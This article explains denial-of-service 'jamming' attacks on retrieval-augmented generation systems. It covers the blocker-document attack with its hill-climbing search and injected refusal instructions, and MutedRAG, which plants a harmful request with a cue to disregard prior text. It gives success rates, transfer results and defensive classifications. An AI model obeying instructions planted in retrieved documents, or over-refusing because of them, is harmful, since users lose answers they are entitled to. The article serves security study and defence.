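# Denial-of-service jamming attacks on retrieval-augmented generation

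## How a planted document can stop a system from answering

A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system answers a question, or query, by searching a collection of texts and giving the best matches to a language model, which writes a reply from them. Firms use RAG to build support assistants, internal search tools and review summaries. A model given the relevant text invents fewer facts, and the operator can update the system by changing the documents instead of retraining the model.

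Anyone who can add a document to the collection a retrieval-augmented generation system searches has some influence over its answers. In a jamming attack, the attacker plants documents that make the system refuse, hedge, or spend far more computation than the query needs. The attack can work without showing the user anything false. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) introduced the name in *Machine Against the RAG*, where they used a single planted text, which they called a blocker document, to stop a system from answering. Some later papers call the attack blocking instead of jamming.

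### From query to answer

Before users send any queries, an embedding model converts every document in the corpus (the whole searchable collection) into an embedding, a vector that is usually a list of several hundred numbers. The model places texts with similar meaning close together, and the system stores their vectors. When a query comes in, the retriever turns it into a vector too, sometimes with a second model made for queries, and scores it against the stored ones.

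Two scores are common. The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Cosine similarity divides that sum by the lengths of both vectors, so that only their direction counts:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

An attacker can raise a document's dot-product score by changing its vector's direction or length, but can raise its cosine similarity only by changing the direction. Suppose a query has the vector (3, 4) and a document has (4, 3). The dot product is 24, both lengths are 5, and the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling the document's vector to (8, 6) raises the dot product to 48 but leaves the cosine at 0.96. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) ran 13 attacks against a range of RAG systems and found dot-product retrieval particularly vulnerable, which they attributed to the extra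 room it gives an attacker to optimise.

The retriever then ranks the documents and keeps the k highest-ranked, called the top-k. The system combines these with the query and the operator's standing instructions to form the prompt. The generator, the language model that writes the answer, receives the prompt as one continuous text.

In a hypothetical case, a traveller asks a review site's assistant whether the hot water is reliable at a certain hotel. The retriever selects the five texts closest to the question by cosine similarity (k = 5). The hotel's owner has posted a fake review that opens by repeating the question, which easily earns a high score because a text that contains the query lies close to it.

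| Rank | Document | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The owner's planted review | 0.93 |
| 2 | Guest review: cold showers on two mornings out of three | 0.86 |
| 3 | Guest review: the boiler failed for a weekend | 0.84 |
| 4 | Local news item about complaints to the council | 0.79 |
| 5 | Guest review: hot water gone by eight | 0.77 |
| 6 | Guest review: lukewarm bath, no refund (not passed on) | 0.74 |

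The five genuine documents would have filled the list, but the planted review pushes the one about the lukewarm bath to sixth place, so the generator never receives it. That loss hardly matters, because the other four still reach the generator and agree with each other, and any careful reader would tell the traveller to expect cold showers. To jam the query, the planted review must also change what the generator does with those four documents, which the attacker can neither edit nor remove.

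### Who can plant a document, and why silence is worth having

Many corpora include text written by outsiders. A system that indexes the web takes in whatever people publish there. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a corpus built from Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. Review sites, forums and social media are also open by design. A company's internal corpus can also contain outside material, such as feedback and support tickets written by customers, and network logs that record outside events. *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, part of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project's list of AI security risks, adds insiders and unverified data suppliers to these sources.

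Attackers differ more in what they know than in what they can write. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the system's outputs. With white-box access, the attacker also has the parameters of a component such as the retriever. An attacker with neither kind of access can prepare the attack on a surrogate, a freely available model that stands in for the real one. Shafran and colleagues defend the assumption that the attacker knows the query in advance by pointing out that many organisations use RAG to fill in standard questionnaires or build a fixed set of phrasings into the product. They also limit their attacker to a single document, reasoning that a burst of similar fake reviews is easy to spot.

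The motives for a jamming attack can be ordinary. A business owner may want to keep bad reviews out of an AI-written summary, someone with a criminal record may want the system not to answer questions about them, and an employee may want to hide customer complaints. The stakes are higher in legal document review and regulatory compliance, where a missing answer can mean a missing piece of evidence.

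Shafran and colleagues give two reasons for an attacker to cause a refusal rather than plant a false answer. Language models often decline to answer, citing missing information or safety, so one more refusal does not stand out. A refusal also cannot be fact-checked, because "I don't have enough information to answer that" makes no claim about the hotel. If the assistant instead told the traveller that the hot water was excellent, the four genuine documents would contradict it, and the traveller would discover the error on the first morning.

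A traveller who gets no answer knows it and can read the reviews instead, whereas one who gets a convincing false answer stops looking. Jamming therefore suits an attacker who only needs the system not to answer. It works best where nobody follows up, such as when software runs hundreds of standard queries and records each refusal as "nothing found".

In security terms, a planted document that makes a RAG system give a false answer attacks its integrity, or correctness, while one that stops it from answering attacks its availability. Unlike a crashed server, a jammed RAG system keeps running and answers every other query normally, so it is unavailable only for one question or topic.

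### Four routes to a lost answer

An attacker can reach that result by filling the retrieved set. In the hotel example, five planted reviews that each score above 0.86 would take all five places, leaving the generator no genuine reviews to read. If the planted texts contain no answer, "I don't know" is the correct reply, and the failure is entirely in retrieval. Filling the set requires at least k planted documents, which takes more work and leaves more traces. PoisonedRAG, a well-known earlier attack, also plants several documents per query, but to produce a false answer.

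An attacker needs less planted material to cause a refusal than to push the genuine documents out of the prompt. The genuine documents stay in the prompt, but the planted document, or blocker, makes the generator decline to answer, supposedly because the information is insufficient or an answer would be harmful. This is a hard failure, meaning that the output is an explicit refusal or a statement that the answer is not known.

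Evasive replies are harder to notice than refusals. The traveller might read that guests' experiences of hot water differ, that older buildings have their own character, and that it is wise to contact the property. This reply is fluent and on topic but doesn't answer the question. A monitor that searches for common refusal phrases would miss it, and the user is less likely to realise that the answer is missing than if the system had refused.

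The last route makes an answer slower and more expensive to produce, though the answer itself may still be correct. A planted document can make the generator produce a long chain of reasoning or a very long reply. The user then waits longer, and the operator, who typically pays by the token (the word or piece of a word that models process), gets a larger bill. Innocent users trigger this expense by asking ordinary questions.

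Zhang and colleagues define denial of service more narrowly. In their benchmark, an attack of this type succeeds only if the system refuses to answer a targeted query, so an evasive or slow reply does not count. They keep a separate category for attacks that block every query containing a chosen trigger phrase, such as a company's name.

### Injection, over-refusal and perplexity

Three ideas from other areas of AI security explain why one text among five can have this effect and how a defender might detect it.

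In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in third-party text, and a model may obey them as if its user had given them. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), trace this weakness to data and instructions reaching the model through the same channel. They compare it to SQL injection, the decades-old trick of typing database commands into a web form. The operator includes retrieved reviews as evidence, but the generator receives them in the same stream of text as the operator's instructions, so it may obey a sentence in one review that tells it to disregard the others. A blocker can use such a command, but some blockers contain no instructions, and a filter that looks for commands will find nothing in them.

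Blocker documents that contain no commands often exploit the model's safety training. Developers fine-tune models on examples and human ratings so that the models decline harmful requests. A model trained this way may also over-refuse, which means it refuses a harmless request because something in it looks unsafe. For example, an overcautious model may refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because of the word "kill". In an ordinary chat, the user's own wording triggers the refusal, but in a RAG system the trigger can also come from a retrieved document, so an attacker can supply alarming words even when the question contains none.

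Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens it is

PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after the ones before it, and the sum runs over all N. Take four tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4: on average the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Plain prose scores low. A string of unrelated word fragments, which is what an automatic search tends to produce when it swaps tokens one by one, can score in the thousands, and a defender can drop documents above some threshold. The filter has obvious trouble with genuine documents that look odd, such as logs and part lists, and it has no grip on a blocker that a person or a language model has written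 in normal sentences.

### Where NIST and OWASP put these attacks

Official classifications cover most elements of jamming but don't list it as a separate attack. Vassilev and colleagues define an availability attack on generative AI as one that disrupts other people's timely and consistent access to a system's outputs or functions. Jamming fits this definition well. They also list availability attacks under indirect prompt injection, in which a third party rather than the user injects the prompt. These attacks make a model fail to give helpful output, disable some of its capabilities, or give it a time-consuming task to do before it replies. The last of these is close to the cost route.

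The taxonomy, however, classifies "knowledge base poisoning" as an integrity attack. Its two examples are PoisonedRAG and the Phantom framework, even though denial of service is among Phantom's goals. It also counts hiding information sources as an integrity attack. A blocker document that contains no instruction and causes a refusal is therefore labeled an integrity attack, although it affects availability. The overlap is understandable, since the attacker does control the output in a sense, but someone who looks up RAG poisoning in the taxonomy will find it presented as a problem of wrong answers.

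OWASP's 2025 list has a similar gap. Its entry on vector and embedding weaknesses, the one most directly about RAG, covers data poisoning that manipulates outputs but does not mention refusals. Its example is a résumé with hidden text that gets an unqualified candidate recommended. Resource attacks fall under a separate entry, *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, which includes "denial of wallet", or running up a victim's bill for pay-per-use computing. The attacker in that entry submits the expensive inputs directly, and the remedies include limiting the number of requests from any one source. Such limits do little against a planted document, because the requests come from many legitimate users and the attacker may send none.

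OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its LLM Top 10 on August 3. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's summary of the guide, unbounded consumption rose from tenth place to sixth, and the entry now focuses on attackers who trigger expensive computation at almost no cost to themselves, especially in reasoning models. It recommends spending caps and controls that count tokens as well as requests, which would also limit the damage from a planted document. The entry on vector and embedding weaknesses fell to ninth, with its scope unchanged.

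### The question sets

Most jamming experiments draw their queries from the same few public collections, which researchers built to test search and question answering, not security. Natural Questions contains questions that people typed into Google, with answers in Wikipedia articles. MS-MARCO, from Microsoft, pairs Bing queries with passages from web pages. Paid writers wrote the questions in HotpotQA, which require combining facts from more than one Wikipedia article. FiQA contains questions about finance and investment, and many of its answers are opinions from online forums.

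The kind of question affects how easy jamming is. A Natural Questions query often has one short answer that a single good passage can settle, whereas a HotpotQA answer fails if one of its supporting passages is missing. On a FiQA question about whether to pay off a loan early, an honest reply may be hedged, so a soft failure is hard to tell from ordinary caution.

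## The blocker-document attack of Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov

Shafran and colleagues released their attack as a preprint in June 2024 and published a larger study at USENIX Security in August 2025. The preprint covered five language models, two kinds of refusal and 50 queries each from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. For the published version, they added a sixth model and a third kind of refusal, replaced HotpotQA with MS-MARCO and raised the sample to 100 queries per dataset. Later researchers use the attack as a baseline, and Zhang and colleagues include all three of its methods in their benchmark as JamInject, JamOracle and JamOpt.

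### What the attacker can do

The attacker can add one document to the corpus but cannot see, change or remove the others. They do not know which retriever or generator the system uses, or how many documents the retriever passes to the generator. But they can question the system as often as they like, read the replies, and rewrite their document between questions. In the hotel example, the owner would post a review, ask the assistant about the hot water, edit the review in light of the reply, and ask again.

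Shafran and colleagues argue that this access is easy to get, because anyone can buy a subscription to many RAG products, such as personnel systems, background-check services and security analysts' consoles. This argument is persuasive for querying the system, but less so for editing the planted document. A customer of a background-check service can query it repeatedly, but the service decides when to reread the web page on which the customer planted the document. The attack also requires the generator, the standing instructions and k to stay the same while the attacker works, and the attacker must know the exact wording of the victim's query.

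The attacker first chooses one of three refusals to aim for, based on insufficient information, possible harm from an answer, or correctness. The attack succeeds whenever the system fails to answer a query that it answered before the attack, even if its response doesn't match the chosen wording.

### A document in two parts

Shafran and colleagues build the blocker document by concatenating a retrieval part, which gets it into the top-k, and a jamming part, which stops the system from answering.

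The retrieval part is a copy of the query. Shafran and colleagues took this trick from *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025), which used it to plant false answers. It gave the hotel owner's fake review its high similarity score, and it usually works even if the rest of the text is nonsense, so the attacker needs no knowledge of the retriever. More than 97% of the blockers reached the top five. They ranked first for 82% of the Natural Questions queries and 50% of the MS-MARCO queries, for which other documents were evidently better matches.

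In the test, the retriever never returned a blocker for any query except its target. The attacker can therefore block the answer to one question without disrupting others and drawing attention, but has to make a new blocker for every question.

Shafran and colleagues compare three methods for creating the jamming part. The simplest is to inject an instruction that tells the generator to ignore the other documents and give the chosen refusal. This requires no preparation and no queries to the target. However, because it is ordinary prompt injection, it fails against any generator trained not to follow instructions in retrieved text.

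Another language model can write the jamming part instead. In the experiments, GPT-4-Turbo received the query and the refusal and was asked to write a short passage (30 words in the preprint) that would lead a reader to answer the query with the refusal. The attacker then tested the passage on GPT-4-Turbo and asked for a new one if it failed, up to ten times. This procedure also comes from Zou and colleagues' attack, with a refusal in place of the false answer. The passages read naturally, and most contain no command.

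Shafran and colleagues' own method is black-box optimisation, an automatic search for a string of tokens that makes the target refuse to answer. The string contains no instruction, and the attacker doesn't need a second language model to write it.

### The search, step by step

The search is a form of hill climbing. It starts from a poor solution, tries small changes, keeps the one that helps most, and repeats.

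1. The attacker fills the jamming part with 50 tokens of meaningless punctuation and attaches it to the query.
2. They pick one of the 50 positions at random and draw 32 replacement tokens for it. The draw favours tokens that are frequent in ordinary text, but leaves out the 100 most frequent, such as "the", which almost never help.
3. They now have 32 versions of the document, each with a different token in that position. They put each version into the corpus in turn, ask the target question and record the reply.
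4. Using an embedding model of their own, they measure how close each reply lies to the chosen refusal and keep the version whose reply lies closest.
5. They pick a new position and repeat, up to 1,000 times.

In symbols, the attacker keeps version b*, where

b* = argmax over b = 1, …, 32 of cos( E(A_b), E(R) )

Here A_b is the system's reply when version b is in the corpus, R is the chosen refusal, and E is the attacker's embedding model, which can differ from the target system's.

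Suppose the hotel assistant starts by warning of cold showers, and this reply has a similarity of 0.20 to "not enough information". Thirty-one of the 32 replacements barely change the reply. With the other one, the assistant writes that guests complain about the water but the reviews leave the cause unclear, which raises the similarity to 0.35. The attacker keeps that token and builds on it. If the attacker had recorded only whether the assistant refused or answered, this token would have looked no better than the others, because all 32 replies still answer the question.

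The similarity score is only a rough guide, though, and a search that follows it can pass over a working blocker. In one test the target model, Llama-2-7b, explained at length that it could not tell how many seasons the series *Goliath* had. This obvious refusal had a similarity of only 0.34 to the target refusal but 0.78 to the original, correct answer, because it repeated so much of the question's subject matter.

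An early-stopping rule, set at 100 steps (presumably 100 in a row without improvement), usually ended the search long before the thousandth step. The average was 160. With 32 versions per step, that makes

160 × 32 = 5,120

rounds of editing the document and querying the target, for one blocker against one question. A search that ran to the limit would take 32,000. In the preprint the average was 250 steps, or 8,000 rounds. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, reran the attack as a baseline for their own and counted an average of 3,913 model calls and about 3.5 million tokens per blocker, which is the same order of magnitude.

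The researchers ran the search on their own machines, using two A40 GPUs. Each step took 8 seconds for the models with 7 billion parameters and 12 seconds for those with 13 billion, so an average search took between about 20 minutes and half an hour.

Most steps of the search must have left the text unchanged. With 50 tokens in the jamming part, 78% of them were still the original punctuation at the end. If every step had replaced a token, only about 4% of the positions would have escaped 160 random draws. The same holds at other lengths. The reported percentages imply that the search altered about 6 tokens out of 10, 9 out of 30, 11 out of 50 and 12 out of 100. Changing roughly a dozen tokens seems to be enough however long the jamming part is, which fits the finding that its length had no clear effect on the success rate. Shafran and colleagues take the untouched tokens as a sign that a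 better search is possible.

Research on jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into producing forbidden output, has yielded several stronger search methods, but most need the model's gradients or token probabilities, and a RAG customer sees neither. As their one alternative to hill climbing, Shafran and colleagues adapted AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of texts and recombines the best of them, and ran it on 20 queries against Llama-2-7b. With the query placed in front of each text, AutoDAN jammed 35% to 50% of the queries using the black-box similarity score and 35% to 55% using token probabilities. Hill climbing jammed 30% to 45%. Each query accounts for five percentage points, so no method was clearly better. The similarity score, which needs only the text of the replies, did about as well as the score that requires token probabilities.

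Hill climbing jammed 30% to 45% of queries here, compared with 60% to 72% in the main experiment, which used the same model, retriever and question set. The rates can vary this much from one small run to another.

### Success rates on six open models

The main experiment tested the optimised blockers on six open models, using two retrievers (GTR-base and Contriever), two question sets and three target refusals, which gives twelve jamming rates per model. Natural Questions comes with a corpus of 2.6 million Wikipedia documents and MS-MARCO with 8.8 million web documents. The systems retrieved five documents per query, so a retrieved blocker appeared alongside four genuine ones.

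| Generator | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Mean of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 58% | 72% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1 | 44% | 73% | 58% |
| Llama-2-13b | 51% | 60% | 55% |
| Vicuna-7b | 41% | 54% | 46% |
| Vicuna-13b | 31% | 50% | 40% |
| Mistral-7b | 28% | 45% | 36% |

One planted document stopped the systems from answering about half of the questions they could otherwise answer. The results depended most on the generator and very little on the choice of refusal, and the two retrievers gave similar results on most models. Llama-2-7b was the easiest model to jam, although it was the most trustworthy of the models compared on a well-known benchmark, so the ranking does not follow the usual safety scores.

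The percentages exclude questions that a system failed to answer before the attack, and some models failed to answer many. Llama-3.1 with Contriever had answered only 49 of the 100 Natural Questions queries, so its 73% jamming rate, the highest for any set of optimised blockers, amounts to about 36 jammed questions.

### Which method works best

The injected instruction and the model-written passage went through the same tests. The averages below cover all six generators, with Contriever as the retriever.

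| Question set and refusal | Optimised text | Injected instruction | Model-written text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, insufficient information | 53% | 82% | 37% |
| Natural Questions, safety | 56% | 57% | 23% |
| Natural Questions, correctness | 52% | 42% | 24% |
| MS-MARCO, insufficient information | 51% | 70% | 33% |
| MS-MARCO, safety | 50% | 42% | 17% |
| MS-MARCO, correctness | 46% | 35% | 20% |

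The optimised text works almost equally well for every type of refusal, but the injected instruction's success depends on the type. With Mistral, an instruction to claim insufficient information worked on 82% of the Natural Questions queries, while an instruction to refuse on safety grounds worked on only 21%. The systems' standing instructions already told the generator to reply "I don't know" when the documents were insufficient, so the first injected instruction matches behaviour the operator has approved, whereas nothing in the standing instructions supports calling a question about a television series harmful.

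Shafran and colleagues describe their search as competitive with instruction injection, worse on Natural Questions but better on MS-MARCO. That is fair as an average over the three refusals, but an attacker needs only one. An attacker who only wants to stop the system from answering would always choose the refusal that claims insufficient information. For that refusal, the one-line instruction, which required no queries to the target, matched or beat the optimised text on average with both retrievers and both question sets.

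The case for the search therefore depends on what happens when a generator stops obeying instructions in retrieved text. Developers have tried to make generators do this by adding warnings to the prompt and by training models to rank instructions by source. A string of odd tokens contains no instructions, so a defence that only teaches the model to ignore them may miss it. However, the string's high perplexity makes it easy to filter out.

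Model-written passages avoid both problems, because they contain no command and read like prose, but they were the least effective of the three in nearly every setting. Their success also depended heavily on which model wrote them. When Shafran and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with Claude 3 Opus, the success rate fell by half on average. For a question about where a certain film was shot, GPT-4 wrote that the details were hard to establish, and the system gave no answer. Claude wrote an ordinary description of the film, and the system answered as usual. GPT-4 sometimes refused to write a blocker, for instance when the question concerned the central idea of a poem and the target response was a safety refusal.

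This comparison varied both the kind of text and the amount of tuning, so it doesn't show that natural text makes a poor blocker. The attacker gave the writer one generic request and tested the result only on the writer, with no feedback from the target and no genuine documents alongside. The optimised text was tuned using thousands of rounds of feedback from the target.

### The blocker or the missing document

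A blocker pushes a genuine document out of the top five retrieved documents. If that document contained the answer, the system might fail to answer for that reason alone, and the blocker's 50 optimised tokens would be irrelevant. Shafran and colleagues tested this possibility in an appendix, using up to 50 Natural Questions queries and three generators.

Using the clean corpus, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov counted the questions that the system answered with five retrieved documents but not with four. They also planted cruder documents: the query alone, the query with the starting punctuation, and the query with 50 random tokens. The ranges span the results for the three refusals.

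| What the generator receives | Llama-2-7b | Vicuna-7b | Mistral-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four genuine documents, nothing planted | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| Query alone planted | 17–20% | 0% | 7–10% |
| Query and punctuation planted | 22–24% | 0% | 7–10% |
| Query and random tokens planted | 10–15% | 3–5% | 7–10% |
| Query and optimised tokens planted | 63% | 39% | 41% |

Losing a document explains little of the attack's success. For Vicuna-7b it explains none, since the model still answered every question after the loss, and the jump to 39% comes entirely from the optimised text. For Llama-2-7b, roughly a third of the attack's success needs no optimisation. A planted document that merely repeats the question stopped the model from answering almost a fifth of the queries, and adding punctuation raised that to nearly a quarter.

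The four-document control covers only Natural Questions, where several passages often contain the same short answer and losing the fifth-ranked one rarely matters. HotpotQA would have been a harder test because its questions draw on multiple articles. In the preprint, jamming rates were 52% to 97% on HotpotQA and 30% to 81% on Natural Questions. Displacement may account for some of that difference.

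Planting more blockers for the same question did not help either. With a second blocker, the jamming rate on Llama-2-7b fell from 66% to 44%, and with a third it was 46%. On Vicuna-7b the rate went from 39% to 21% and then 24%, and on Mistral from 47% to 22% and then 28%. Each blocker worked about equally well alone. Shafran and colleagues suggest that the blockers interfere with each other because the search tuned each one for a prompt that contained no others.

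### Moving a blocker to another model

Blockers depend even more on the generator they were made for. Shafran and colleagues tested blockers made for one model on the other five, keeping the corpus and retriever the same and counting only questions both models could answer. Success rates ranged from 0% to 19%.

Even those figures may overstate how well the blockers transfer. On Llama-2-7b, transferred blockers prevented answers to between 1% and 16% of the questions, whereas the unoptimised document of query and punctuation had prevented 22% to 24%. On Mistral, transferred blockers prevented 0% to 8% and the unoptimised document 7% to 10%. The two experiments used different samples of queries, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think that the optimised tokens helped against these models. Transferred blockers worked best against Llama-3.1, with rates of 13% to 19%. That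 model had failed to answer 41 of the 100 questions without an attack, so it may be easier to stop from answering.

Jailbreaking strings transfer between models much better than blocker documents do. Shafran and colleagues attribute this to how much of the input the attacker controls. Someone jailbreaking a chatbot writes nearly all of it, while their attacker contributes one document and does not control the standing instructions, the query or the other four retrieved texts. They expect that tuning a blocker on several models at once would improve transfer, but did not try it.

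Transfer rates were also low for larger and commercial models. The researchers tested eight, including the 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and models from the GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 families. The highest rate was 13%, for GPT-4o-mini, and the other seven stayed at 9% or below. Some of these models refused questions even without an attack. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, would not say where *Sex and the City* takes place because the question triggered its filter for sexually explicit content.

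A blocker made for one model seldom works on another, but the larger models may still be vulnerable to blockers made for them. To test this, the researchers ran the search directly against three commercial models. They used the insufficient-information refusal, a shorter stopping threshold of 50 steps, and ten questions that each system had answered before the attack. The attack blocked answers to three of the ten questions on GPT-4o-mini, one on GPT-4o and three on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

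The attack can work on commercial models, but ten questions are too few to estimate its success rate well. For one success in ten, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 45%, and for three in ten, from about 7% to 65%. These intervals include both a negligible risk and the rates seen on the open models. Shafran and colleagues call their evidence on larger models inconclusive.

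The models tested are also old. Llama 2 and Vicuna date from 2023. Google Cloud's *model versions* page lists Gemini 1.5 models as retired in May and September 2025, the latter a month after the paper was published. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, though according to eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* (2026) the company left it available to developers at that point. The 2025 table therefore doesn't measure the risk to a system built today. But the attack still works on at least one newer model. When Li and colleagues ran the same search directly against GPT-5.2, it blocked answers to 19.5% to 25.2% of the questions, depending on the question set.

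### Five thousand rounds against a live system

In the laboratory, a new version of the document takes effect at once, but outside it the attacker has to wait for the system to index each version. The attacker's search takes 5,120 rounds on average, and each round needs a new edit. If an edit took one minute to appear in the retrieval results, an average search would last about three and a half days. If the system reread its sources once a day, the search would last 14 years.

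The traffic would also look strange, because the attacker asks the same question thousands of times, word for word, and rewrites the same short document between requests. A review site that limits edits, or an operator who watches for repeated queries, would stop the search without knowing anything about jamming. Li and colleagues similarly object that constant probing raises the risk of detection, and add that it ties the blocker to one model and one set of neighbouring documents. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may get far fewer queries and leave that case to future research.

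A budget of thousands of edits is unusually large for an attack on RAG. The attack in *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) uses six exploratory questions, one write to the corpus and one final question to check the result. The comparison is not exact, because that attack aims for a false answer instead of a refusal.

An attacker could keep the operator from seeing the search by running it on a private copy of the target, where 5,120 rounds take half an hour. The transfer results show that the copy would need the same generator as the target. The threat model assumes that the attacker doesn't know the system's components, but some operators disclose which generator they use. Knowing the retriever is less important, because copying the query into the blocker gets it retrieved with both retrievers tested. The attacker would also have to guess which genuine documents will be retrieved alongside the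 blocker, and Shafran and colleagues leave open whether a blocker tuned against one corpus still works in another.

The injected instruction only requires a generator that follows instructions in retrieved text. The attacker doesn't need to edit the document repeatedly, have a copy of the target or guess about the other documents.

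## MutedRAG and safety warnings: setting off a model's own guardrails

Shafran and colleagues' injected instruction was less effective at triggering safety refusals, perhaps because the questions themselves looked harmless. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025) describes MutedRAG, an attack that plants a harmful request that any well-trained model will refuse, such as one for bomb-making instructions. When the generator finds this request among its retrieved documents, it refuses to answer the user's unrelated question.

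The attack works by triggering the system's guardrails, which include both the refusals developers train into a model and the separate classifiers some developers add to screen its inputs and outputs. A planted text can trigger the classifiers more easily than the trained refusals.

### A forbidden request and a cue

In the hotel example, the owner's review would repeat the question about hot water and then ask for help with a serious crime. The generator might ignore this request, because it also has the traveller's question and could answer it from the four relevant reviews. Suo and colleagues therefore wrap the request in a short cue telling the model to disregard what came before and treat the request as its new question.

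The cue is ordinary prompt injection, except that it tells the model to answer rather than refuse. The refusal comes from the model's own training and is in a sense correct, because the model should decline the request. Its only mistake is attributing the request to the wrong source.

The requests come from JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful requests in ten categories. Suo and colleagues picked requests at random and kept the cue's format the same. Their attacker doesn't query the target system or see its documents, so the attack needs none of the trial and error in Shafran and colleagues' search.

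In the black-box version, the attacker puts a copy of the target query in front of the cue, as in the blocker-document attack, so each planted text serves one query. In the white-box version, the attacker uses the retriever's parameters to make one text serve several queries:

1. The attacker converts all the target queries into vectors and computes the similarity of every pair.
2. They go down the list and group each query with the later ones whose similarity to it reaches a threshold, set at 0.95 in the main experiment. No query joins more than one group.
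3. They take the central query of each group as a first draft of the retrieval part.
4. They improve the draft with a beam search, which extends several candidate texts in parallel and keeps the best.

The search ranks the candidates by

S_total = S_sim + α · S_nat

where S_sim is the candidate's average similarity to the queries in the group, S_nat measures how natural the text looks to an open language model, and α sets the weight of the second term. The hotel owner could use this method to write one review that the retriever returns for questions about hot water, warm showers and the boiler.

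### Results on eight models

Suo and colleagues tested the attack on Natural Questions, MS-MARCO and HotpotQA, with Contriever as the retriever and five documents per query. They first removed the questions that went unanswered without an attack, which were 13% on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO and 43% on HotpotQA. That left 2,995 target queries on Natural Questions, 6,070 on MS-MARCO and 4,232 on HotpotQA, compared with 100 per dataset in the blocker-document study.

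The table gives the success rates of the black-box version. For comparison, the last column gives the rates for passages written by GPT-4, the method that Shafran and colleagues also adapted from PoisonedRAG. Both attacks planted one text per query.

| Generator | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO | GPT-4's passage, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 97% | 69% | 58% | 75% |
| Llama-2-13B | 91% | 63% | 65% | 43% |
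| Gemini | 91% | 52% | 48% | 23% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 95% | 69% | 45% | 23% |
| GPT-4 | 79% | 25% | 25% | 2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 95% | 48% | 45% | 32% |
| Vicuna-13B | 93% | 41% | 43% | 8% |
| Vicuna-33B | 65% | 32% | 26% | 42% |

MutedRAG beat the model-written passages on every model and corpus. Its margin was widest on Vicuna-13B, which failed to answer 93% of the HotpotQA questions under MutedRAG and 8% with the model-written passages. The models in this comparison date from 2023 and 2024, and later tests found such attacks weaker on newer models.

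It is less clear that the guardrails caused the lost answers. Suo and colleagues did not run the obvious control, which would put a harmless but unrelated question inside the same cue. A model that follows the cue and searches a set of hotel reviews for the answer to an unrelated question will find nothing. The experiment's instructions told the model to admit when it didn't know, and the study counts "I don't know" as a successful attack. Some of the lost answers may therefore be due to the change of subject alone.

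The study also doesn't compare MutedRAG with a plain command to refuse. In Shafran and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, a one-line instruction to claim insufficient information worked on 82% of queries on average across six open models, more than MutedRAG achieved on any of its eight models. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different wording and mostly different models. Still, these results give an attacker little reason to use text about bombs unless the target model ignores direct commands to refuse.

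The figures for some models are probably too high as well. Suo and colleagues screened the questions once per corpus and used the same targets for all eight models, while Shafran and colleagues screened them separately for each system. If a question passed the common screening but Llama-2-7B could never answer it, it would still count as a successful attack on that model. This may partly explain why Llama-2-7B failed on 75% of the HotpotQA targets even with the weaker attack.

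HotpotQA was the easiest corpus to attack on every model. With GPT-3.5 as the generator, the success rate on HotpotQA was 95% when the retriever was Contriever, 77% with ANCE and 64% with a version of Contriever trained on MS-MARCO search data. All three retrievers returned the planted text for more than 99% of the queries. The generator and the planted text were the same each time, so the difference must come from the other four documents or the order of the five. Plausibly, the attack succeeds less often when the model also receives good evidence, and HotpotQA is easier to attack because retrievers often find only part of the evidence for its questions.

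### How many queries one text can block

The white-box version's best result is its economy on HotpotQA, where 785 planted texts covered 4,232 queries:

4,232 / 785 ≈ 5.4 queries per text

The planted texts made up 0.015% of the corpus. The retriever returned one of them for about 98% of the queries, and GPT-3.5 refused to answer 92% of all target queries, almost as many as when each query had its own planted text. The attack was much less efficient on the other two corpora. The last two columns of the table divide the number of questions GPT-3.5 failed to answer by the number of texts planted.

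| Corpus | Texts planted (white-box) | Queries per text | Queries reached | Blocked per text, white-box | Blocked per text, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 785 | 5.4 | 98% | 5.0 | 0.95 |
| Natural Questions | 1,467 | 2.0 | 68% | 1.1 | 0.69 |
| MS-MARCO | 2,490 | 2.4 | 43% | 0.7 | 0.45 |

On MS-MARCO, the grouped texts missed more than half of their targets because the retriever often failed to return them. An attacker who wanted to block as many questions as possible would therefore do better with the simple black-box method. Grouped texts that did reach the generator worked at least as well as copied queries. On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 refused 82% of the queries for which the retriever returned a white-box text and 72% of those for which it returned a black-box one.

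Even before the beam search, the drafts reached 88% of the HotpotQA queries. On Natural Questions, 1,468 texts reached 1,452 queries, slightly fewer than one each, so most texts can have reached little more than their own central query. The fivefold saving seems to depend on target questions that the retriever already places close together. An attacker who wants to hide one hotel's cold showers might have such a set, but an attacker with a list of unrelated questions would not.

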